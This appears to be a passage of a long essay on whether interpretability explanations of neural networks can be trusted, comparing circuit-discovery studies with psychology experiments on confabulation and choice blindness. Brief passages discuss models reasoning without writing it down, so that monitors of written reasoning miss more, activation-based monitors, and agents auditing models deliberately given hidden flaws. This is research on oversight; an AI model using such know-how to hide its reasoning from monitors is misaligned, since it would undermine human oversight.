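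Well-known examples can escape this kind of scrutiny. Bricken and colleagues introduced the problem of polysemantic neurons with a famous one in InceptionV1 that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata now argues that researchers misread this neuron and that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The same article quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Researchers can test the idea, since a bare V should excite the neuron and a car seen from the side should not. If Cammarata is right, "cats and cars" was still an accurate description of the pictures, but researchers were wrong to conclude that the two had nothing in common. For years, that conclusion helped to persuade researchers that networks store unrelated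 things together.

### Judging explanations by their use

Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed what it wants from explanations. In the priorities statement of December 3, 2026, Lindsey writes that the team historically aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems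 on which it could measure progress empirically.

Even an incomplete explanation can be tested by whether it helps with a task, and for some uses this gives interpretability part of the measure of success it has lacked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method, which turns activations into passages of text, on models that researchers had deliberately given a hidden flaw. AI agents had to find the flaw. Agents that could read the passages did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the flaw. Passages that would have read the same whatever the model was doing could not have helped them. However, the test scores the investigation as a whole, so an agent might succeed because of one accurate phrase in an otherwise invented passage.

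Lindsey also thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that directly inspect a model's internal activations. Developers can score these monitors similarly, by counting missed incidents and false alarms.

The team also investigates misbehaviour and explains its findings to the public. Usefulness is a much weaker check in these investigations, because a satisfying story can end one even if the story is false. A better check is to run the model again without the suspected cause and see whether the misbehaviour stops. Without that test, investigators may be judging the explanation mainly by how convincing people find it.

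## The view that the evidence fits many accounts, whoever reads it

The results of a good test can fit several accounts, as they did for the refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. People who hold the third view think this is usually the case, and that the problem comes more from the evidence than from the person interpreting it.

### Two mechanisms with the same outputs

Suppose a corridor light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this rule XOR, short for "exclusive or". One device could follow it by checking whether at least one switch is up and whether both are, and turning the light on if the first is true and the second is false. Another could check whether only the left switch is up and whether only the right one is, and turn the light on if either is true.

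| Left | Right | At least one up | Both up | Only left up | Only right up | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody could tell the devices apart by flipping the switches, but someone who opened them up could, because only one has a part that becomes active when both switches are up.

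Statisticians call an unknown quantity identifiable when different values of it would produce different data, so that enough data would reveal the true value. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to interpretability. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard of validity, so the answer depends on the standard. The corridor light has at least two valid explanations if an explanation only has to match the outputs, but it may have only one if the explanation also has to match the parts inside the device.

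Looking inside a neural network is of limited help, because neurons carry numbers and a researcher has to decide what the numbers mean. Suppose a network controls a lamp with two switches. Neuron *p* counts the switches that are up, neuron *q* counts the switches that are down, and the output is the smaller count, so the lamp lights only when exactly one switch is up (the XOR rule). One researcher treats any nonzero activity as a signal. On this reading, *p* detects "at least one up", *q* detects "at least one down", and the lamp lights when both signals are present. Another researcher treats only an activity of 2 as a signal. Then *p* detects "both up", *q* detects "both down", and the lamp lights when neither signal is present. Both accounts fit every input and every activation.

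An intervention can distinguish the two accounts. With one switch up, *p* and *q* are both 1. If we force *p* to 2, the lamp should stay on under the account based on "at least one up" and go off under the account based on "both up". It stays on, because the smaller count is still 1.

### Every explanation of a very small network

Interventions don't always narrow the possible explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could search for its explanations almost exhaustively. They first tested every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates such as AND and OR. They found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

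They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each might be running. Here they set a stricter standard. Whenever they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm and made the matching change in the network, the two had to give the same output. They found 159 places that met this standard, some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading, and preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the choice to one. The number of readings fell when a network had to learn several rules at once, but there was no clear further drop beyond four rules.

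These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different neurons. A circuit that works may well still work with an idle connection added, so many of the 85 circuits could differ only slightly. But the two algorithms that passed the intervention test give different explanations of how the network gets its answer.

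A network with six hidden neurons is also far smaller than a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept this but reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why it would. They found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

### Two published accounts of one network

The two conflicting studies that Lan and colleagues cite both concern small networks that learn to combine shuffles. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same result as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle with the same result.

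Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and finds the shuffle that matches the product. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the set-up and reached a different conclusion. In their account, neurons check simple facts about the combined shuffle, such as whether it puts card 1 in position 5, and 25 of these checks are enough to pick out any of the 120 shuffles. Apart from one trivial case, they found no sign that the network multiplies matrices. They also found that most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted their own.

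They then tested their account with interventions. As they had predicted, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 0% when they reversed the sign of the signal from one of the two shuffles, and stayed at 100% when they reversed both. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, ran the same interventions on a network for which they knew this account could not be true, and got results in the same direction. So although the interventions could have refuted the account, the results were only weak evidence for it.

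Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had correctly described individual neurons without working out how the neurons combine. They proposed a third account that joins the two descriptions. To test it, they turned it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network without trying every pair of shuffles. The better an account describes what the network does, the higher this minimum should be. Their account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. The program they built from Stander and colleagues' account guaranteed nothing for any of the networks, though Wu and colleagues caution that a failed guarantee is not strong evidence against an account. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

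Lan and colleagues blame inconsistent methods for the conflict, but one team had deliberately copied the other's set-up. It seems more likely that each team found a real pattern and explained it with a mechanism that the pattern didn't require. Sorting this out took about twenty months and a third team. To speed up such corrections, Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would annotate a claim with replications, criticisms and failed attempts. Its software would warn readers when something the claim depends on turns out to be false.

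### Explanations as estimates

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues trace many of the field's fragile findings, including plausible explanations of random networks, to a lack of identifiability. Different explanations may predict the same data, or the network itself may contain several routes to the same output, so that when a researcher blocks one, another takes over. They recommend estimating an explanation from data and stating the uncertainty, as a statistician would for the effect of a drug.

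Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for circuits. Many automated methods score how important a connection *e* is on each of *n* prompts, average the scores, and keep the connections with the largest averages:

average score of *e* = ( *S*₁(*e*) + *S*₂(*e*) + … + *S*ₙ(*e*) ) / *n*

The average depends on which prompts the researcher happened to use. In GPT-2 small, the measured effect of a connection typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. With a popular shortcut for estimating the effect, the variation was often larger than the average.

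To see what this does to the finished circuit, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new sets of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and extracted a circuit from each. They compared circuits by their overlap:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72 at that level. Changing the settings could lower the overlap further. In one model, two versions of the same method produced circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.09. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 such redraws.

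They also warn that instability doesn't prove that several accounts are valid. Noise causes instability too, but more data or better methods reduce noise, whereas a lack of identifiability would remain even with unlimited data. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, have since separated some of the causes. An improved scoring method generally made circuits more stable when they drew new prompts, so part of the instability was noise. But when they reworded the prompts for a grammar task in GPT-2 small, the wordings fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common, and they concluded that the model really does handle the two groups differently. Two analysts who reported different circuits could then both be right, because the task would have no single circuit.

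The circuit a researcher finds can depend more on the method than on the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two scoring methods on six tasks and five models, using circuits made of attention heads and other large components. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. With that method, ablating another task's circuit harmed a task almost as much as ablating its own. A researcher could easily present such a circuit as the way the model does addition, when the model also needs most of its parts for other tasks.

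### The same question analysed 15,840 ways

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts would describe a circuit in the same way if they studied the same system with the same tool.

GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John going to the store. Mahale listed seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to score connections, what to replace a switched-off connection with, how to measure success, and how large a circuit to keep. Every option came from published work. Mahale preregistered the plan, which had 18,480 combinations of options. One scoring option crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, and 8,279 of those produced no circuit under the rule for choosing its size. The remaining 7,561 each produced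 a claim.

Fixed code wrote the claims. In the main analysis, each claim stated which layers dominated the circuit (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed in size, which makes nine possible claims. Two analyses picked at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The maximum, if all nine claims were equally common, would be about 88.9%. The most common claim, given by 41.1% of the analyses, was that a distributed set of components in the early layers was responsible. The second most common, given by 28.5%, was that a sparse set in the late layers was responsible. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

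Mahale then checked whether analysts could remove the disagreement by agreeing on some of the choices:

| Analyses compared | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| All 7,561 | 73.2% |
| Only those with the same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Only circuits of equal size, with size left out of the claim | 27.1% |

Agreeing on how to measure success helped more than agreeing on any other single choice. The last figure is still above the 20% limit Mahale set in advance.

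Circuit size clearly accounts for much of the disagreement. The two most common claims may describe parts of the same process, though Mahale considers them contradictory. In the well-known account of this task, some heads detect the repeated name and later heads copy the other name to the output. A small circuit might include little except the late steps, while a large one includes many early connections. Someone who read only one of the claims would still get a misleading picture of the model.

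Claims differed in 27.5% of pairs of equal-sized circuits that the methods found, compared with 42.3% for circuits that Mahale drew at random. The methods therefore detect something real about the model, but not enough to make the claims agree.

The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model. Larger models could give more or less consistent claims. Because code wrote the claims, the study also can't show what people would have written, or whether an expert would have rejected some of the circuits as obviously poor. Using code is partly a strength for the third view, because code has no expectations or favourite theory, and its claims still depended heavily on settings that different analysts could all defend.

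### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Researchers can find different circuits without disagreeing about the mechanism, if those circuits do the same thing in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) tested this on a copying task. A model sees a string of unrelated words, later sees the start of the string again, and has to supply the word that came next. The researchers used four sets of words, ranging from rarer to more common, and a fifth set that mixed them. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

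In the largest model, circuits from the same set of words differed almost as much as circuits from different sets, which weakens the initial impression that the models treated rare and common words differently. The average overlap was 0.39 within a set and 0.37 between sets. The researchers then took the connections that appeared for only one set and added them to a core that all the sets shared. These connections improved performance on the other sets 81% to 97% as much as on their own set. In every model but the smallest, the connections that most sets shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

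Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the circuits in those networks did compute different things. A smaller experiment on grammar gave results consistent with those of the copying experiment, but neither tested for differences at individual word positions or between features inside a component.

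These results are encouraging for researchers looking for the mechanism, since the circuits seem to share the important part, but they also suggest that interpreting a single circuit can mislead. A researcher who extracted one circuit for rare words and one for common words could have written a convincing but probably wrong account of how the model treats rare words specially.

Mahale argues that this reply doesn't apply to the GPT-2 circuits. Two of those circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, almost exactly what we would expect if their successes were unrelated. But many of them barely perform the task. About a third had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and made their mistakes on different examples, which is weak evidence that they reached their correct answers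 in different ways. The circuits that Makou and colleagues compared mostly worked well, recovering at least 80% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. Both studies could therefore be right. Good circuits may be versions of one mechanism, but the published settings also produce many poor circuits, which can lead researchers to almost any conclusion.

### Unbiased and biased analysts

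Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why an analyst without any bias could still go wrong. For two accounts *A* and *B* and evidence *E*:

*P*(*A* | *E*) / *P*(*B* | *E*) = [ *P*(*E* | *A*) / *P*(*E* | *B*) ] × [ *P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*) ]

If both accounts predict the evidence equally well, the first bracket equals 1, and the analyst should favour *A* over *B* exactly as much as before seeing the evidence. If ten incompatible accounts fit equally well, one of them is true, and nothing else favours any of them, then an analyst who picks one has a 10% chance of being right, however carefully they study the same evidence.

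A biased analyst would be hard to catch for the same reason. In Mahale's study, 48% of the claims pointed to early layers and 44% to late ones. Someone who believed that the model does this task in its late layers could choose a published setting that points to late layers, apply it correctly and report the result accurately. A reviewer who reran the analysis would get the same answer. A second analyst with the same belief might choose a similar setting, and their agreement would look like a replication.

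Such an account is at most partly confabulated. The analyst may have used the evidence to reject hundreds of other accounts, and would have rejected different ones if the evidence had been different. But the evidence did not lead the analyst to choose *A* over the nine other accounts that remained. If the analyst sincerely believes that it did, and says so, that part of the account is confabulated, even if *A* is true.

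Some people may not need a unique account. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model could likewise accept several accounts, as long as their predictions continue to match. But two accounts that fit every prompt so far can make different predictions about the next one, and people who investigate a model's misbehaviour usually want to know what it will do in new situations.

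Most of this evidence concerns circuits, and the problem may be less serious for simple labels. Bricken and colleagues labelled one feature "Arabic script", and its top-activating examples include Farsi and Urdu, which rules out "the Arabic language" as a rival label. Researchers can often distinguish two accounts by finding an input or an intervention for which the accounts predict different results. But they must first think of the rival account, and an analyst who is satisfied with one explanation has little reason to look for another.

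## What experiments on confabulation and choice blindness found

For decades, psychologists have tested people's explanations of their own choices by secretly changing the evidence. Choices are easier to study than neural networks because an experimenter can control what influences people and sometimes what they believe they chose.

### Stockings, detergent and a novel

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgments. In their best-known experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice. When asked whether position might have mattered, almost everyone said no. The researchers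 found the effect by accident, while trying to influence people's choices with smell.

In another experiment, the researchers had 81 students memorise a list of word pairs, including some chosen to influence later answers. They expected "ocean–moon", for example, to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the pair doubled the share of target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. Some of these reasons may well have been right, since about half of the students who gave a target answer would have given it without memorising the pair.

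People also credited influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect as those who had read it reported.

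That last result is the best clue to where the explanations came from. If people who never had an experience describe its causes in the same way as people who did, both groups are probably relying on a shared theory of what moves readers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it. Such an explanation is right whenever the plausible cause is the real one. The researchers were no better than their subjects at judging what had an influence. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, but most of the things they expected to matter had no effect, and many things they had dismissed did have one.

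Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. They also acknowledged that an influence might have been only one of several causes, so people could be right that something else mattered more. Later critics added that choosing between identical stockings is a strange task. Nisbett and colleagues proposed settling the matter by testing whether people explain their own behaviour more accurately than outside observers do. A more serious problem is that accuracy is a poor measure of access to one's own mental processes, because someone without access can guess correctly. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) recount in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that the debate had stalled by the late 1980s.

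The stocking study is still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have misread it by confusing the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. This may defend introspection, but it doesn't defend the shoppers' explanations, because someone who asks a shopper "why did you choose that pair?" usually wants to know the cause.

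The stocking study also doesn't show which shoppers were wrong about why they chose. Position influenced the group's choices, but any one person who took the right-most pair might have taken it wherever it was placed. To show that a person's explanation is false, an experimenter needs to know what caused that person's choice or what could not have caused it.

### Patients with a divided brain

Neurologists studied patients whose surgeons had treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left half controls speech. Each half receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, so an experimenter can show these patients a picture that reaches only the half that cannot talk about it.

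In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw and a snowy scene at the same moment to a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. The claw reached only the left half of the brain and the snow only the right. The patient then pointed to matching pictures, a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The shovel went with the snow, but the left half of the brain, which controlled speech, had no information about the snowy scene. When the researchers asked about the shovel, the patient said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

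This seems to meet all the conditions for confabulation. The explanation was apparently sincere, and the patient would presumably have given the same one if the hidden picture had shown a vegetable garden. But very few people have had this operation, and they had serious epilepsy beforehand, so the case shows that a person can fluently explain an action without any information about its cause, but not how often healthy people do so.

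Confabulation is harder to detect in healthy people because their explanations are usually plausible. Johansson and colleagues point out that a patient's story often contradicts obvious facts, whereas nobody knows what a genuine report of an ordinary choice should look like. They therefore needed a way to collect explanations of choices that people had definitely not made.

### The card trick

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), an experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces and asked participants to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid the cards face down and slid the chosen one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. On some trials, each card had a second card hidden behind it that showed the other face. The experimenter slid over the hidden card while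 covering the original with a sleeve, so the participant picked up the face they had rejected.

The researchers tested 120 people but excluded two who saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly. The other 118 each judged 15 pairs and explained six of their choices, three of which had been switched. Some had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others had no time limit. For half the participants, the switched pairs were fairly similar (averaging 5.7 on a scale where 10 means very similar), and for the other half they were less similar (3.4).

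How many swaps people noticed depends on what counts as noticing. By the strictest measure, participants gave some sign at the time that something had gone wrong on 46 of 354 swapped trials (13%). Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who then claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped faces. Including these later detections, even from people who also picked some wrong faces, raised the total to 26%.

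People who catch one swap start looking for others, so the researchers also recalculated the figures without any trials that followed a participant's first detection. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, give both versions by viewing time:

| Time to look at the faces | Swaps noticed | Swaps noticed, without trials after a first detection |
|---|---|---|
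| Two or five seconds | 20% | 16.6% |
| Unlimited | 36% | 28% |
| All participants | 26% | 20.4% |

The corrected figures describe unsuspicious people better, but they are also lower because the correction removes later trials only from people who had noticed something, and those people may have been more observant.

Participants noticed the swap no more often when the two faces were less similar, even though those faces were hard to confuse. When the researchers described a hypothetical experiment with swapped faces to participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice the swaps.

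The group called the effect "choice blindness". Inattention while looking doesn't fully explain it. In an earlier computer version with 18 people, participants noticed only 37% of the swaps, even though eye-tracking confirmed that they looked at the faces both before and after choosing.

Some of the explanations can't have been true. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say that they chose her for her dark hair. Others could only have referred to the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling. Still others, such as "she has a nice face", fitted both photographs. Johansson and colleagues classed an explanation as false, or as referring to the original choice, only when all three raters agreed.

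The dark-haired example is better evidence of confabulation than the stocking study because one identifiable person gave a reason that could not have produced the choice. But that person may have looked at the dark-haired woman and found that they did like her hair. *Choice Blindness*, an overview by the Lund University group, describes later experiments in which people who had received the wrong face came to prefer it when they chose again. So "I like her dark hair" may accurately report a new preference, even though "I chose her because of her dark hair" is false.

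### Jam, morals and pensions

In a 2006 commentary, James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested that the participants hadn't cared enough about their choices. Few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive, and accepting a new reason may be easier than accepting that one's own action went wrong. They proposed testing moral decisions instead.

In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues in the Lund group ran a tasting stand at a supermarket and recruited 180 customers. Each customer compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell, and the experimenters switched either the jams or the teas. The jars had a lid at each end and a different product in each half. After each sample an experimenter closed the jar and quietly turned it over, so a customer who went back to the jam they preferred got the other one.

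Customers noticed about 14% of the switches immediately and another 6% or 7% at the end. On a further 12% of trials, they remarked that the sample tasted or smelled different the second time, such as stronger or sweeter, without realising it was the wrong product. Even counting these remarks, they detected only a third of the switches. Unlike the people who judged faces, they noticed more switches between the least similar products than between the most similar ones. But they still caught fewer than half of the switches between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or between mango tea and one that smelled of aniseed.

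Half of the customers knew that they would get the product they chose as a gift. This should have made them more careful, but it made no difference to how often they detected the switch for jam, and for tea they detected it much less often with a gift (19.6%) than without one (46.3%). Hall and colleagues think that people without a gift may have claimed to notice switches they had missed. People with a gift may also have been too polite to complain. Both explanations imply that reported detections depend partly on the social situation, which is a problem for every study that relies on people speaking up.

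The group eventually took up Moore and Haggard's challenge. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a survey that altered people's answers on moral questions, including some hotly debated in politics at the time. A related study manipulated people's political answers in the week before Sweden's 2010 election. According to *Choice Blindness*, choice blindness appeared in both studies, and the second manipulation strongly influenced how people intended to vote. An issue's importance alone therefore doesn't prevent choice blindness, although stating an opinion on a survey has smaller consequences than making a decision one has to live with.

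McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, tested a decision that took more work. They asked people to build five imaginary pension portfolios, each with three to six funds from a realistic brochure, and analysed the results of 98 participants. They replaced one fund in the second portfolio with a similar one, and one fund in the fourth with one of clearly different risk. Participants then explained their choices while looking at a screen.

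Participants noticed 24.5% of the similar replacements. The session ended for anyone who noticed one, so only the remaining 74 people saw a dissimilar replacement, and 33.8% noticed it. If everyone who noticed the similar replacement would also have noticed the dissimilar one, the detection rate for dissimilar replacements would be 50%.

Detection was more common among people who took more care and knew more about finance. Each extra minute spent on a portfolio was associated with an increase of 4 percentage points in the chance of detection, and each extra correct answer on a short financial quiz with an increase of 8 points. Each additional fund was associated with a decrease of 6 points. These are correlations, since people decided for themselves how long to take. However, people who already had a pension were 25 points less likely to notice, possibly because the task interested them less.

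In 115 trials with usable recordings, participants didn't notice that the fund they had chosen had been replaced. Independent raters judged that 62% of their explanations described the original fund, even though a different one was on the screen. Another 18% were empty, irrelevant or too general to classify. Only 20% contained details that contradicted the original choice, as when a participant who had picked American and European bonds praised the boom in Asia. The raters resolved doubtful cases in favour of the original choice, so the true share may be higher. Even so, clear confabulations occurred on only about one in seven of the swapped trials with usable recordings. People often miss a swap without making up a reason for the new choice, so the rate of missed swaps (70%) overstates the rate of confabulation.

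### Noticing without saying so

Other researchers have since reported choice blindness with sounds, objects that people chose by touch, and choices on a computer screen. It is well established that many people don't object when they receive something they didn't choose, but much less certain that they fail to notice.

Moore and Haggard also raised the possibility that some participants suspected a mistake but did not want to tell the experimenter. If so, those who then gave reasons were bluffing rather than confabulating.

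Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two photographs on a screen, and in the second, 23 people judged faces. Each person saw 30 pairs, and eight times the computer then showed them the picture they had not chosen. They looked at it for five seconds while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise and arousal, and then explained their choice. The experiments did not use sleight of hand, which could have convinced people that a swap was impossible. Afterwards the researchers explained the swaps and asked participants which pictures had been wrong.

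Participants often noticed swaps that they didn't report. Their pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap. The results depended strongly on how easily people could tell the pictures apart. Grassi and colleagues call these findings conclusive evidence of "covert detection" and doubt that choice blindness is as general as earlier studies suggested.

The experiment gives good reason to distrust the lowest detection figures, such as the 13% for faces, but it is weaker evidence that people consciously notice nearly every swap. People's pupils can widen at an unexpected picture without their working out what is wrong. Participants who learn that some pictures were switched can also guess which ones by looking for those they like least. They also had more opportunities to become suspicious with eight swaps instead of three.

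The Lund researchers have several replies. After testing nearly 500 people, they wrote that many were "utterly surprised" to learn about the swaps. Someone who had secretly noticed a swap would also be unlikely to say that they would notice a hypothetical one. In the supermarket, Hall and colleagues revealed the trick before asking whether people had detected it, which should have encouraged false claims of detection more than silence. Customers who missed a switch were also as confident in their choice as customers whose products hadn't been switched.

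These replies make it very likely that some participants noticed nothing, but they don't show how many. Johansson and colleagues had "no doubt" that most people would spot the swaps immediately if told to look for them. Their experiments measure what people do when they have no reason to suspect a swap.

### What a guided interview changes

Petitmengin and colleagues accepted that people usually don't know how they make decisions, but thought they could find out with help. They repeated the card trick with the Lund group's photographs and unlimited viewing time. For two of each participant's three swapped choices, they asked for reasons in the usual way, and the results resembled the original ones.

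For the third, the experimenter handed the card back face down and began an interview meant to return the participant to the moment of choosing, with questions about what they had been seeing, hearing and feeling. Whenever the participant drifted into general comments or justifications, the interviewer led them back to that moment. After these interviews, participants detected 80% of the swaps.

This is the largest improvement in any of these studies, and it counts against the idea that the original choice leaves no trace. But unlike in the usual procedure, participants tried to recall their choice in detail before they saw the wrong face. Someone who has just spent several minutes remembering a blonde woman will be startled to see a dark-haired one. The interview helped people remember what they had chosen, but it may not have given them their real reasons, because a person can remember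 a face perfectly and still be wrong about what drew them to it.

People who detect a swapped card may still not know what influenced their choice. To test whether their reasons are accurate, an experimenter would have to influence the choice in a known way, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the word pairs, and see whether people who had a guided interview were more likely to identify the influence.

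### How the false reasons sounded

The most useful result for judging explanations comes from comparing what people said about swapped and unswapped choices. Before the experiments, the Lund group expected huge differences, because a person explaining a choice they never made should hesitate, stay vague or sound less sure.

Johansson and colleagues gave the explanations from their 2005 study to raters who didn't know which choices had been swapped. The raters found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain the explanations for swapped and unswapped choices were. After a swap, people were no more likely to laugh or to say that they had no reason. They questioned their own motives more often, but only in 5% of the explanations.

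Most of these explanations were short, averaging fewer than 40 characters, which left little room for differences. For the 2006 analysis, Johansson and colleagues therefore collected new ones from 80 people and encouraged some of them to talk for up to a minute. The long explanations averaged 97 words. The researchers excluded failed recordings and swaps that people had noticed, which left 163 explanations of swapped choices and 228 of real ones.

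The researchers compared more than thirty features of the language in the explanations, including words such as "perhaps" and "I think", pauses, sentence complexity and signs that other researchers associate with lying. They found two differences, both in the long explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words in explanations of real choices and 7.8% in explanations of swapped ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 material, and neither would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for so many comparisons.

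The researchers acknowledge that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. But with the same methods, they found more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so they would probably have found a difference of that size if swapping the choices had produced one.

Moore and Haggard thought this similarity was "particularly telling", since it suggests that people may explain real choices by the same process that they use for swapped ones. That is possible, but the similarity alone can't establish it, because different processes can produce similar explanations. In their reply, the Lund group claimed only that introspections about some kinds of decision may sometimes be confabulated. Moore and Haggard agreed that people are prone to invent reasons for what they do. They mainly defended a different kind of self-knowledge, which is knowing that one is acting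 and what one intends to do.

Nobody knows how many of the reasons for unswapped choices were real. If most were, people can give false reasons that sound just like true ones, and if few were, confident false reasons are even more common than the swapped trials suggest. Some participants may have noticed a swap and politely said nothing, but the reasons they gave were still invented, and raters couldn't tell them from the reasons for unswapped choices. Confidence was equally uninformative in the supermarket, where customers rated their certainty at about 8 out of 10 whether they were defending the jam they had chosen or the one they had turned down. Fluency, detail and confidence are therefore very weak evidence that a reason is real.

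## Whether those findings apply to experts who interpret evidence about something else

The shoppers and the people who judged faces were explaining their own choices, whereas an interpretability researcher who labels a feature is explaining a network. The researcher can keep the snippets on the screen and reread them, while someone defending a swapped photograph has to remember which face they chose. The researcher also has training and can collect more data.

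If a customer's reasons change to fit a swapped jam, those reasons can't explain the original choice, but an analyst whose label changes to fit swapped snippets has read the evidence properly. With experts, the worry is that their account will stay the same after a swap because it came from what they expected to find.

### Annotators who compared AI answers

The experiment closest to interpretability work, in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), tested people judging text written by AI. Developers often train language models on such judgments. An annotator picks the better of two answers, and the model learns to write answers like those that annotators prefer.

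Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked each of them to choose between the answers in 20 pairs. For ten of the pairs, participants then had to justify their choice on a page that displayed only one answer. Six of those pages displayed the answer they had picked, and the other four displayed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their selection.

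Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. But nine people who hadn't objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants may have noticed and said nothing. This matters for confabulation, because someone who justifies an answer they know was swapped is bluffing rather than confabulating. Wu argues that it makes no difference to developers, who receive the same misleading data either way.

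Language models, with some manual checking, sorted the justifications according to the answer they drew on. In 34.5% of the swaps, people gave reasons that matched the answer they had chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen. In 21%, the reasons matched the substituted answer. In another 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to trace to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". The rest were the objections.

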